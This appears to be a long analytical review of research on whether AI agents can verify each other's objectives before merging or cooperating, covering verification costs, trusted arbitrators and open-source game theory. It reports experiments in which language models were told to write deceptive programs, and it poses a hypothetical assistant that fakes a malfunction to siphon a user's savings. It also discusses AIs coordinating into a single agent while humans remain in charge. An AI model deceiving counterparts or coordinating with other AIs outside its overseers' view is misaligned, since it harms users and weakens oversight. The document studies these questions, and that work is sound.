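Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. If each spouse makes some decisions and they cannot always talk beforehand, some of their actions will conflict. They could avoid this by letting one spouse decide everything while taking the other's interests into account. But the other would object, because a spouse with sole control would have no incentive to keep considering the other's interests. So each prefers to keep some power and accept some inefficiency. Ngo thinks countries make a similar choice when they accept the inefficiencies of democratic competition.

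Suppose a fully unified plan is worth 10 to each of two agents, A and B, and keeping separate powers is worth only 8 to each because some of their actions would conflict. By giving A sole control, B gets 10 if A continues to count B's interests and 0 if A stops. B should keep its power unless it thinks A is more than 80 per cent likely to continue.

Joint construction avoids this danger if the agents can write both utility functions into a new machine, since neither agent then controls it. Ngo's argument concerns agents that cannot do this and can only build a coalition by relying on existing agents. If nobody can write down what A wants, the coalition has to keep asking A, which leaves A with some power over what the coalition does.

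Some arrangements work well without anyone verifying an objective. To divide a cake, Alice can cut it into two pieces she values equally, and Bob can choose the piece he prefers. Each gets at least half the cake's value by their own standards, even if neither knows what the other likes. Ngo prefers rules like this to a fixed formula partly because they let each side protect its interests in situations nobody foresaw during negotiations. He accepts that not every problem has such a neat solution.

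Dai's procedure could make these coalitions more stable. Ngo worries that if Alice and Bob toss a coin for the whole cake, the loser will have a strong incentive to break the agreement. Two opaque agents could instead move their networks and resources into a jointly built machine, whose readable code carries out the toss or any other rule they agree on. Neither network would need to understand the other's objective. The agents would merge their resources but not their goals, and would still lose out whenever a combined objective would have produced a better plan than the rule did.

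### Impossible or expensive

Some of these arguments suggest that agents cannot verify each other, while others show only that verification would take a lot of resources. The comparison with MRI scans is in the second group, since the 2023 questioner said only that AIs would need much better interpretability. One reply was that sufficiently intelligent AIs would see the benefits of coordination and solve the problem. This is far from certain, since even a large advantage in intelligence may not be enough. Leskelä notes that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of the connections in its brain. But she does not claim that checking for hidden changes in the environment is impossible, only that it takes a lot of resources.

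Other kinds of checking may become much cheaper. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) argues that AI is rapidly reducing the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements, and envisages agents that verify things cheaply for the people they represent. But an agent can check that a seller delivered the goods without knowing the seller's objective, so the cost of ordinary deals could fall sharply while objectives remained expensive to verify.

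Ngo told Dai that if AIs can work out each other's real goals, they do not need joint construction, and that if they cannot, his objection stands. But an agent that knows its counterpart's goals may still need a way to stop it from breaking a deal. Ngo's argument also leaves out agents that are fairly sure of each other's goals but not certain. Suppose that B's check leaves it 95 per cent sure that A's stated objective is real, and that a jointly built successor would be worth 10 to B if it is and 0 if it is not. Keeping its power would be worth 8 to B. B would expect 9.5 from merging, so it could spend up to 1.5 on the check without being worse off.

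## The view that verification is a cost to be weighed against the gain

On the third view, agents would approach a merger much as a person approaches buying a house. The buyer pays a surveyor, accepts that the survey may miss something, and goes ahead if the house is worth the price and the remaining risk.

Leskelä made the fullest case for this view in 2020, in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between advanced AIs. She asks whether each method of making a commitment credible suits many kinds of agreement, works for AIs of many designs, and is within the agents' resources. She finds potentially serious drawbacks in every method but thinks at least one could work in many plausible futures. Agents could also combine methods so that one makes up for another's weaknesses, though this helps less if the main weakness is the amount of resources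 required. She concludes that in many cases success will depend on whether cooperation yields enough surplus to cover a great deal of joint effort.

A commenter in the 2019 online discussion of Dai's ideas made a similar point in economic terms. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient arrangement, but that in practice they are stopped by transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. The commenter said that merging into one agent with a compromise utility function is equivalent to reaching Coase's efficient arrangement. If a lack of information keeps the agents from merging, that obstacle is also a transaction cost.

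### When a merger is worth the risk

Suppose that A is deciding whether to merge with B. Let q be the probability, before any check, that B's stated objective is false, and let m be the share of false objectives that the check misses. A gains G by merging with an honest counterpart and loses L by merging with a dishonest one. The check costs a fee c, and honest agents always pass it. A should pay for the check, and merge if B passes, when

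(1 − q)·G − q·m·L − c > 0

B is honest with probability 1 − q, and A then gains G. With probability q·m, B has lied and the check misses it, so A loses L. In the remaining cases the check catches the lie, so A doesn't merge and loses only the fee.

The following illustrative figures all use G = 10 and q = 0.1.

| Loss if B deceives A (L) | Fee (c) | Share of lies missed (m) | Expected value to A |
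|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 (no check) | 100% | −1 |
| 100 | 2 | 10% | +6 |
| 100 | 2 | 40% | +3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 10% | −3 |

A loss of 100 might be everything A owns, in which case a successful merger would add a tenth to A's resources. The loss could be 1,000 if B would turn those resources against things A cares about. The merger would then be worth −1 even if the check were free, and A would need a check that missed fewer than 7 per cent of lies at the same price to make the merger worthwhile. With a loss of 100, A could pay up to 8 for the check that misses 10 per cent.

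Sometimes A should not check. If the loss is 100 and the better check is available, A does best to merge unchecked when q is below about 2 per cent, to check first when q is between 2 and 40 per cent, and to stay separate when q is higher. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar thresholds in a model of workers who can hand a task to an AI. When checking is costly, a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can change whether the worker does best to do the task, delegate it with a check, or delegate it without one.

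B has to make the same calculation about A. If the merger is worth 6 to A and −1 to B, A may still be able to get a deal by offering B a larger bargaining share. A fixed verification cost mainly affects whether there is a deal. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) reaches this result for a principal who offers an agent a contract to do work with a particular language model. A small fixed cost never changes the principal's best choice of share, but a large enough one makes the contract not worth offering.

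The rule treats q as fixed, although a counterpart that expects a check may behave differently. It also requires A to know m, which is harder to estimate than the fee because nobody has a record of the lies a check failed to catch. With a loss of 1,000, the merger is worth +2 if the check misses 5 per cent of lies and −3 if it misses 10 per cent. Someone who believes that opacity stops agents from merging could therefore accept the rule but still argue that, for trained networks, nobody can estimate m closely enough to use it.

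### What a merger has to beat

G is the gain over A's best alternative, which may be quite good. In the earlier example of a coalition in which each agent keeps some power, a fully unified plan was worth 10 to each agent and separate powers were worth 8, so G would be only 2.

The researcher Matthew Barnett expects AIs with different values to trade and compromise under a system of laws. He argues that even a powerful agent usually does better this way than by going to war, because war wastes resources and the agent might lose. Shahidi and colleagues, like Obadia, expect AI agents to make such dealings cheaper, but in *The Coasean Singularity?* they also foresee congested markets and sellers who obscure their prices. Horton (2026), summarising the same work, adds that agents will lower the cost of verifying identities.

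Better contracts make trading a stronger alternative to merging, so merging stops being worthwhile at a lower verification cost. Suppose that merging with an honest B is worth 30 to A and trading with B is worth 20. The gain from merging, G, is then 10. If the loss from being deceived, L, is 100, A could spend up to 8 on the better check. If better contracts raise the value of trading to 25, G falls to 5 and L rises to 105, because a deceived A also forfeits the improved trade. The limit then falls to about 3.5. If trading becomes worth 28, the limit is about 0.7.

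Contracts are a weaker alternative to merging when nobody can enforce them. In Dai's example of the two countries, the stronger one could lose the die roll and invade anyway, so a treaty alone would be worth little. G is high in such cases, but L is probably high too, since a rival that would break a treaty could do great damage with its victim's resources.

Agents might try to limit the danger by merging in stages. If A hands over a tenth of its resources, G and L both fall to a tenth, so the odds are no better than before, and a fixed fee of 2 would exceed the whole gain from the first stage. Staging helps only if A learns something about B's honesty from each stage, and Leskelä warns that most agents would stay honest while the stakes are low. A commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, the forum version of her essay, replied that if low-stakes honesty earned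 little trust, fewer schemers would bother with it, and it would become better evidence again. The commenter added that agents could use their early dealings to steer towards a future in which many small interactions decide important matters, so that honesty would remain advantageous.

Developers could choose between separate agents and a joint one before building either. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* says that developers who want to prevent costly conflict between AIs can build separate but compatible systems or one joint system. Compatible systems would have less to gain from merging later, and building a joint system would make a later merger unnecessary.

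### An arbitrator with far more compute

If A and B are too evenly matched to verify each other's objectives, they could use a system more capable than either. Leskelä imagines several agents of similar ability jointly building an arbitrator with vastly more compute than any of them, which would examine an agent and report whether its commitments are sincere. Because all the builders would watch the work, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased the result. The arbitrator would only verify commitments, not punish anyone, which Leskelä thinks would make it easier to accept for agents that disagree about what society's rules should be. She also hopes its builders could stop agents from using it for extortion.

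She suggests three ways an arbitrator could come about. AI laboratories or safety organisations could prepare one in advance, AIs could build one after deployment, or an agent that others happen to find unusually credible could take on the role in return for security and resources.

It is unclear how much more capable the arbitrator would need to be. Since greater intelligence alone may not make large networks readable, Leskelä expects the arbitrator to rely partly on an agent's origins, its history and slight inconsistencies in its behaviour. A commenter on the forum version was more optimistic and questioned her comparison with the nematode. As far as the commenter knew, researchers don't have the worm's equivalent of weights, so they can't run its nervous system as a program. An arbitrator would have all of an agent's weights and could run them. The commenter thought examining an advanced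 network might well be easier than hiding intentions in one.

Leskelä considers the resources needed to run the arbitrator a major weakness. The arbitrator must stay well ahead of agents that keep improving, so it must keep growing, and the agents must support this growth out of what they gain by cooperating. Once they have made the most valuable deals, the remaining gains may be too small to sustain it. But she suggests that they might no longer need the arbitrator by then. If few valuable commitments are left to make, the agents have probably settled into a fairly cooperative state, and they would have had to support the arbitrator only through an unstable early period.

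### Checking in pairs or through a hub

The arbitrator looks easier to justify when many agents share it. A group of 1,000 agents contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If checking each pair takes 2 units of resources, checking them all takes 999,000. A single trusted arbitrator could check each agent once, using 2,000 units in total. The agents could therefore spend up to 997,000 units on building the arbitrator and making sure they can trust it before pairwise checking would use fewer resources.

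The difference is this large only if any agent might want to deal with any other. Agents that simply wanted to form one successor could merge in pairs, then merge the resulting successors in pairs, and so on. This would take 999 mergers, each with its own checks.

The economist Douglas Diamond explains banks in a similar way in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (1996). In his example, a firm borrows $1 million from 10,000 people who each lend $100. Only the firm can see its profits, so without monitoring, the lenders have to threaten to shut it down whenever it pays too little. Sometimes they will shut down a firm that was merely unlucky, which wastes an expected $200,000. Monitoring the firm would avoid this waste and cost one person $200. But if every lender did it, they would spend $2 million, twice the size of the loan.

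The lenders can appoint one monitor, but they then have to give it a reason to do the job honestly. Let K be the cost of monitoring once, D the cost of keeping the monitor honest, S the saving from monitoring, and n the number of lenders. Appointing a monitor is worthwhile when

K + D ≤ min(S, n·K)

In the example, S is much smaller than n·K, so S sets the limit. The lenders can afford to spend up to $199,800 on keeping the monitor honest.

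### Who checks the arbitrator

The agents would also have to check the arbitrator, and this could be the hardest check of all. A system able to identify the objectives of trained networks would probably be a trained network itself. The agents could watch it being built and still not know what objective its training had produced, which was Ngo's objection to joint construction.

A corrupt arbitrator would also do more harm than a mistake within one pair, because it could mislead all 1,000 agents at once. For an agent that would lose 1,000, even a 1 per cent chance of corruption means an expected loss of 10, more than the 9 it expects to gain from merging. One commenter asked Leskelä whether building the arbitrator amounted to creating a singleton, one agent in control of everything. Her arbitrator would have no power to punish, but it would have more compute than anyone else and would have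 seen inside every agent. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) raise the related concern that when AIs hand out tasks to other AIs, a central coordinator is a single point of failure and can become a bottleneck.

One reply is that the agents may be able to keep the arbitrator honest without reading it. *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1984) shows that a monitor is easier to keep honest if it handles many different cases. A bank with many independent borrowers can predict their total repayments fairly closely. If it cannot pay its depositors, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, so the depositors can penalise it without inspecting its loans.

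The same reasoning could apply to the arbitrator. Suppose it examines 1,000 agents, 100 of them are lying, and it is expected to miss 10 per cent of lies. About 10 liars should then pass. If it turns out later that 60 passed, the arbitrator has been careless or corrupt, and the agents could take a deposit it had put up beforehand. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) works out when a contract can give a monitor the right incentives, even if its observations are private and take effort to make. The agents could also send the arbitrator decoys that lie about their objectives, and pay it for each one it caught.

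Such incentives suit an arbitrator that handles a long series of modest cases. They give much less protection when everyone merges at once, because the liars might reveal themselves only after nobody was left to collect the deposit. An arbitrator waiting for that opportunity would catch every decoy until then.

### Trust networks and temporary delegates

Leskelä's cheaper alternative uses trust that already exists. Suppose agents A and B trust each other because they share many internal modules, and B and C trust each other because of their shared history. A and C have very different internals and no direct reason to trust each other, but they can verify their agreements through B. In a larger population, agents could sell such evaluations to each other alongside their other work, so nobody would have to build a central system.

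B would presumably want something in return. Leskelä points to the Myerson value, a formula from cooperative game theory that rewards players for connecting others. Each player receives the average, over every possible order of joining, of what it adds to what the connected players can achieve. Suppose that A and C can create a surplus of 6, but only if B vouches for them. All three are then essential, so whoever joins last adds the full 6. Each is last in a third of the possible orders, so each receives 2, although B contributes only trust. If A and C could verify each other directly, they would receive 3 each and B would receive nothing.

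Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar chain for delegated tasks. When A gives B a task and B passes part of it to C, A may be unable to monitor C. B monitors C instead and sends A a signed report. A then needs assurance only that B is good at monitoring, which a trusted third party could certify. But the signature proves only who wrote the report, and B could still be mistaken or colluding with C. The risk of error also grows with each link. If each of five links is sound with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the whole chain is sound with probability of about 0.77. Leskelä presents the network as a rough sketch and calls the step to practical scenarios shaky. The number of links depends mostly on how the agents came about, although human developers could deliberately create more.

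Training a delegate in the open for one negotiation has a weakness besides opacity and enforcement. Following work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, Leskelä notes that the sender must first convince the other side that it has really committed the delegate to its new goals. The other side may therefore spend less effort examining the delegate's past, but it still has to check the sender.

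Simple automatic devices are easier to check than any of these. Leskelä's examples include a nuclear system that sensors alone can trigger. Such devices can make a threat credible, but they are too crude to carry out a complicated agreement, and an intelligent agent may have arranged the devices' surroundings in its own favour.

### Why verification costs differ between pairs

Leskelä concludes that verification will cost more between some agents than others. She expects the cost to depend on physical location, similarity of design, shared history, moral motivations and willingness to cooperate. An agent choosing a partner would take this into account. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* notes that a principal may come to favour models whose output costs less to verify.

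Experiments with current models show that history has this effect. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) put four agents in a game in which they escape if one of them submits the correct four-part password. Each agent knows one part and can pay a coin to work out another instead of relying on a teammate. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it, but if nobody submits one, a randomly chosen agent dies. Three agents ran the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that could make it perfectly reliable.

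Chen compared the same models with and without memory of earlier games. When the scripted partner was always right, the four more capable models made roughly 60 to 85 per cent fewer checks with memory. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. If the partner failed in the first game, Opus still made 2.1 checks per game in the games where the partner was right. Excessive checking also hurt performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and had the lowest score in every scenario, and across the scenarios with failures, 99 per cent of its agents' deaths came from the penalty for submitting nothing.

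The experiment shows that models buy fewer checks when a partner has a good record. It does not show that buying fewer would be safe before a merger, because the partner in this game could be unreliable but could not scheme. Tomašev and colleagues also expect trust to lower the cost of monitoring. They expect the costs and the level of confidence to differ between delegating to a sub-agent whose abilities are fully known, to an agent that has earned trust, and to a stranger.

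The pairs of agents that are easiest to check may not have the most to gain from merging. Two copies of one system could examine each other relatively easily, but they bring the same abilities to a merger. Agents with different specialisms might gain more from combining but find each other harder to understand.

If costs vary this much, mergers need not all become possible at once. Barnett argues that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees and will grow gradually. He expects AI power to concentrate slowly enough for people to notice and respond, and doubts that AIs will coordinate flawlessly while humans are still in charge. He also said that current AIs cannot merge. When someone objected that engineers routinely merge models by combining their weights, Barnett answered that he meant forming a single agent that pursues both sets of values, and he doubted that combining weights reliably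 does this. Another critic pointed out that even if the ability grows gradually, sufficiently advanced AIs could still act as one agent.

The decision rule also allows sudden changes, because each merger is a yes-or-no choice even if m and c fall smoothly. In a varied population, pairs would cross the threshold one at a time, but if most agents were variants of a few systems, a small improvement in checking could make thousands of mergers worthwhile at about the same time.

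## What open-source game theory assumes about access to the other agent

Open-source game theory gives exact results about what agents can achieve by reading each other's programs. Most of these results concern the prisoner's dilemma, which *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) illustrates with two charitable funds. Each fund has $10,000 to give away. Each values a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both clean their streets, each gets 30,000 units. If both fight global warming, each gets 40,000, because it also values the other's donation. But if only one fights global warming, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. A fund gains 10,000 by cleaning its streets whatever the other does, so both clean their streets and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

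### Programs that cooperate only with copies

Suppose each fund instead submits a program that reads the other fund's program and then decides where the money goes. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this setting in 2004 and introduced the term program equilibrium. The simplest cooperative program, which had already appeared in the 1980s, compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

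Two CliqueBots form a stable pair. With the payoffs from Dai's version of the dilemma, an owner who switches to any other program gets at most 1 instead of 3, because the other owner's CliqueBot then defects.

Cooperation between the pair is also very brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a single comment to one copy's code, which doesn't change how it runs, is enough to make the other copy defect. An owner could give the program a list of acceptable partners, but would have to choose them beforehand.

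Exact copies are rare among trained systems. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that two agents built on language models would need the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions to be identical. Agents considering a merger have different objectives, so if those objectives are part of their programs, the programs cannot be identical.

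A program could also run the other program, but if both start this way, neither finishes. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that avoids this by cooperating outright 1 per cent of the time and otherwise running the other program and copying its move. When two of these meet, the chain of simulations runs for about 100 steps on average before one program cooperates outright, and every program before it copies that move. An owner who switched to a program that always defects would get 5 one time in a hundred and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 1.04, compared with 3 from cooperating.

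### Programs that look for a proof

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", can cooperate with programs that aren't copies of itself. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Barasz and colleagues first published this program under the name FairBot. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

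The outcome is harder to predict when two DupocBots meet, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. They do cooperate, provided that the maximum proof length is large enough. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports putting the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. About 95 per cent guessed that the programs would reach the search limit without finding a proof, and so defect.

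Two DupocBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It states that if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both DupocBots cooperate. If P had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The proof system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P.

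The proof avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let Ψ be the sentence "If Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate."
2. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The programs could then extend it into a proof that both of them cooperate.
3. Each program would find this longer proof and cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is exactly what Ψ states.
4. Steps 2 and 3 have therefore proved Ψ. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

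Two DupocBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Critch and colleagues also show that DupocBot cooperates with a program that tries to prove the weaker claim that its opponent will cooperate if it does.

Access to code doesn't always lead to cooperation. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, because the same argument now produces a proof of defection, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled a question that Critch and colleagues had left open, showing that when the two kinds meet, DupocBot defects and the more trusting CupodBot cooperates and does worse.

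### What the results take for granted

Results in open-source game theory assume that each agent sees the other's whole program and that this is the program that will run. They also assume that each agent has enough compute to work out what the other's program will do, and that reading it doesn't reduce the agent's payoff.

An agent built on a trained network could meet the requirement to show everything, but doing so would expose its secrets. It would have to hand over its weights, instructions, memory and any software around the network that affects its choices.

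Open-source game theory assumes that a neutral system runs the programs the players submit, so no player can show one program and run another. Real agents would need something like joint construction or remote attestation to get the same guarantee, whether they run on hand-written code or model weights.

Learned weights cause the most trouble when an agent tries to predict what the other program will do. Prediction can be difficult even for programs a few lines long. Duclaux and colleagues studied eight short programs and could not fully settle how DupocBot fares against two of them, because the answer depends on an open problem about the length of proofs. The available compute can also change the outcome. In an example from Critch and colleagues, a CupodBot faces a program that always defects. If it considers only proofs of up to 10 characters, it finds no proof that its opponent will defect,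 so it cooperates, but if it considers proofs of up to a billion characters, it finds one and defects.

The simplest search tries every possible string of characters in order, so its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that a search that happened to start with the right proof would finish in a fraction of a second. The other agent could therefore help by supplying the proof, which is easy to check. But someone must first be able to write the proof, and DupocBot defects against an opponent whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if that opponent would have cooperated. A large trained network is likely to be too tangled.

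Simulation looks more promising, because an agent can run a network without understanding it. But the network's move depends on what it reads about the agent simulating it, so the simulation must also include that agent's program. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note that at least one of the two networks would then have to take in a network at least as large as itself, but most successful networks are orders of magnitude larger than their inputs. They knew of no successful attempt to train general-purpose networks to read each other in full.

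The assumption that reading another agent takes no effort is false for code and much further from the truth for weights. The payoffs in these games leave out the computation needed to search for a proof or run a simulation, and agents may behave differently in games that include it.

### Behaviour in one game and an objective

Even if all these assumptions held, the results would not give an agent everything it needs to know before a merger. DupocBot proves that its opponent will cooperate in one specified game, but it does not find out what the opponent or the opponent's owner wants. Duclaux and colleagues note that the programs they study do not refer to payoffs. The same DupocBot could represent a fund that wants clean streets or an AI that wants staples, and a proof about its next move would be valid in either case.

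For the two funds, this hardly matters. Suppose the second fund secretly cares about buying weapons, which it values at 3 units per dollar, instead of cleaning streets. If both programs provably send the money to fight global warming, the first fund still gets its 40,000 units. But if the funds merged, the successor would divide its efforts between their objectives for as long as it existed. It would buy weapons in some situations that nobody had listed beforehand.

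The agents could try to list more games and prove how each program behaves in all of them. The result would be a very detailed treaty that covered only the situations on the list. A proof that the successor always maximises the agreed combination of U1 and U2 would cover every situation, but it would not show that either function was the real objective of the agent that supplied it.

Open-source game theory applies to one part of the merger, the handover of resources. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would like to hold something back while the other transfers its resources. A program that transfers only if it can prove that the other will transfer would remove this temptation. Like contracts, such programs also give agents a way to cooperate without merging.

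### Cooperating on the basis of one number

Agents may be able to cooperate without seeing each other's full programs. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, each program receives only a noisy measure of how different the two programs are. In their simplest example, each program has a threshold and cooperates if the measured difference is at or below that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

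If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose that one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect occasionally. The gap is now 0.1, so that player's program cooperates 80 per cent of the time and the other program cooperates 90 per cent of the time. The player who lowered the threshold gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from the other program's, so its expected payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. Neither player gains by changing its threshold, so cooperation is stable.

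With a suitable measure of difference, this one number can support every cooperative outcome that full access to the code can. But the measure must be credible and reflect how the programs make the decision at hand. One suggestion is that a mediator might provide it. The mediator would then have to examine both programs and be trusted to report honestly, so it would take over the work of verification.

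The researchers also tested the idea on neural networks, in a more complex game where full cooperation gives each player −1 and full defection gives each −5. They first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random opponents, then trained pairs of networks against each other. In 26 of 28 runs, the pair settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.8. Without the first stage, the networks generally defected. So networks can learn to use a similarity signal, but in these experiments they needed initial training designed for that purpose.

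Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent and had them play a single prisoner's dilemma. Six of the models always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent, in 7 of 10 trials, and stopped cooperating at higher scores.

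In the same study, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise. A counterpart could easily exploit such an agent by arranging for it to see a high score and then defecting. Even a genuine score would measure how similarly two agents decide, not whether they want the same things. Two copies of one model could reason identically for owners with opposing goals.

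### How strongly agents must respond to each other

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces the text of a program with adjustable numbers, which brings the theory closer to machine learning. In the basic model, each player sets one number. A higher number makes both that player and the other player more likely to cooperate, and the effect on the other player depends on a coupling strength, γ. At γ = 0, neither player responds to the other's number, while at γ = 1, each responds to it as strongly as to its own.

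Each player repeatedly adjusts its number in whatever direction raises its own payoff. If both start out cooperating about half the time, they learn to cooperate more when γ is above

γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. With payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, γ* is 3/7, or about 0.43. At the starting point, cooperating more often costs a player 1.5 per unit of probability, but the same increase by the other player is worth 3.5. Raising the number therefore pays if the other's response is more than 1.5/3.5 as strong as the player's own. In a harsher dilemma, where a lone defector gets 6 and mutual defection pays 2, the threshold rises to 5/7.

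Above the threshold, learning starts out toward cooperation, but the result may not be stable. At γ = 0.7, a player facing a fully cooperative opponent could still raise its payoff from 3 to about 4 by lowering its number. It would then defect most of the time, while the opponent, responding less strongly, would still cooperate most of the time. At γ = 1.5, lowering the number no longer raises the payoff, and full cooperation is stable.

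A further experiment used small neural networks to determine how players respond to each other, and also let the players learn the strength of the response. Networks that started above the threshold learned to cooperate, but those that started with no response to each other did not reliably do so.

This model still assumes full access to the other player's numbers. It also fixes their meaning in advance, since a higher number always makes cooperation more likely. An agent reading a real network's weights would have to work out what they mean.

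### Replacing the code with a belief

Duclaux and colleagues relax the assumption of full access more directly. In their model of partial transparency, each program receives a belief instead of its opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to every program the opponent might be running. A program cooperates if it assigns enough total probability to opponents it would cooperate with. The required probability is called its caution. At a caution of 0.8, a program must be at least 80 per cent sure that its opponent is one it would cooperate with.

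The experiments used eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Each player scored 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 3 and the other player scored −1. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available evidence removes, from 0 to 1. They varied it in steps of 0.01 at nine levels of caution. At each combination, they calculated the stable outcomes and simulated populations in which higher-scoring programs became more common.

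With full transparency, some stable outcomes involved full cooperation and others full defection. In a mixed stable outcome, both players cooperated 11 times out of 18, for an average payoff of 1.5. In every fully cooperative outcome, each player chose DupocBot at least one time in nine. Every simulated population ended up cooperating fully.

With partial transparency, full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. At a caution of 0.8, with evidence based on how programs behave, every stable outcome was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became stable and every simulated population reached it. This threshold fell to 0.14 at a caution of 0.5, or to 0.07 if the evidence came from similarities in the programs' code. At a caution of 1, programs cooperated fully only with full transparency.

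These figures depend on an assumption about the outcomes, and the researchers could not determine whether it holds. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

The experiments support the view that agents can cooperate without complete verification if they accept some error. How much error they can accept depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, where merging would gain A 10 or lose it 100, A would need to be about 91 per cent sure that B was honest. That corresponds to a caution of 0.91, which would require a transparency above 0.48 in this model. A real agent would also not have a list of eight possible counterparts whose behaviour it already knew.

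Even a long report on a counterpart may be worthless if the counterpart could have produced the same report while planning to defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always change its program's move without changing what the other sees, the stable outcomes are the same as if neither saw anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both defect. A counterpart tested only on certain inputs has this freedom on all the others if it can tell the tests from the real interaction.

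### Readable programs from unreadable models

A language model can take part in these games by writing a program to play for it, much as an agent might send a readable negotiator. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models understand such programs by showing 12 models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked whether each strategy would cooperate for 10 rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and still 84 per cent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Newer models may do better, but a 12 per cent error rate would be high for an agent about to hand over everything it owns.

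The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Before writing a new program, each copy could read the program its opponent had used in the previous match. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their payoffs, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards, as the models relied more on what had happened in earlier matches.

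The deceptive models were the only ones that often wrote programs designed mainly to mislead a reader. They tried this even though the programs were readable, but they did not do much better than their opponents. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time as the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. A model given any of the three instructions could have good reason to submit such a program, so a reader who understood every line might still not know which instruction the model had received.

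## How a price on verification changes what agents do

Open-source game theory mostly treats reading another agent's program as free. When reading costs something, an agent may skip it, and a counterpart that expects this may cheat. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn what it is about to do.

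### A trust game with a fee for checking

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant works honestly, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble could instruct the assistant to fake a malfunction and siphon off all $150,000. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the outcomes are:

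| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice has no way to check Bobble's objectives, she declines to merge. Merging unchecked is better for her only if Bobble defects less than 20 per cent of the time, and Bobble would always defect against someone who was sure to trust it.

Bobble therefore shares some of the assistant's source code. Alice can now pay a programmer 7 to run the assistant in a closed environment and see what it will do. The assistant cannot tell this test from a real interaction. If the test shows that it will cooperate, Alice trusts it, and otherwise she walks out.

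Bobble still defects sometimes. If it never did, every check would waste 7, so Alice would stop checking, and Bobble could then gain by defecting. Cooperation is stable only if neither side can be sure what the other will do.

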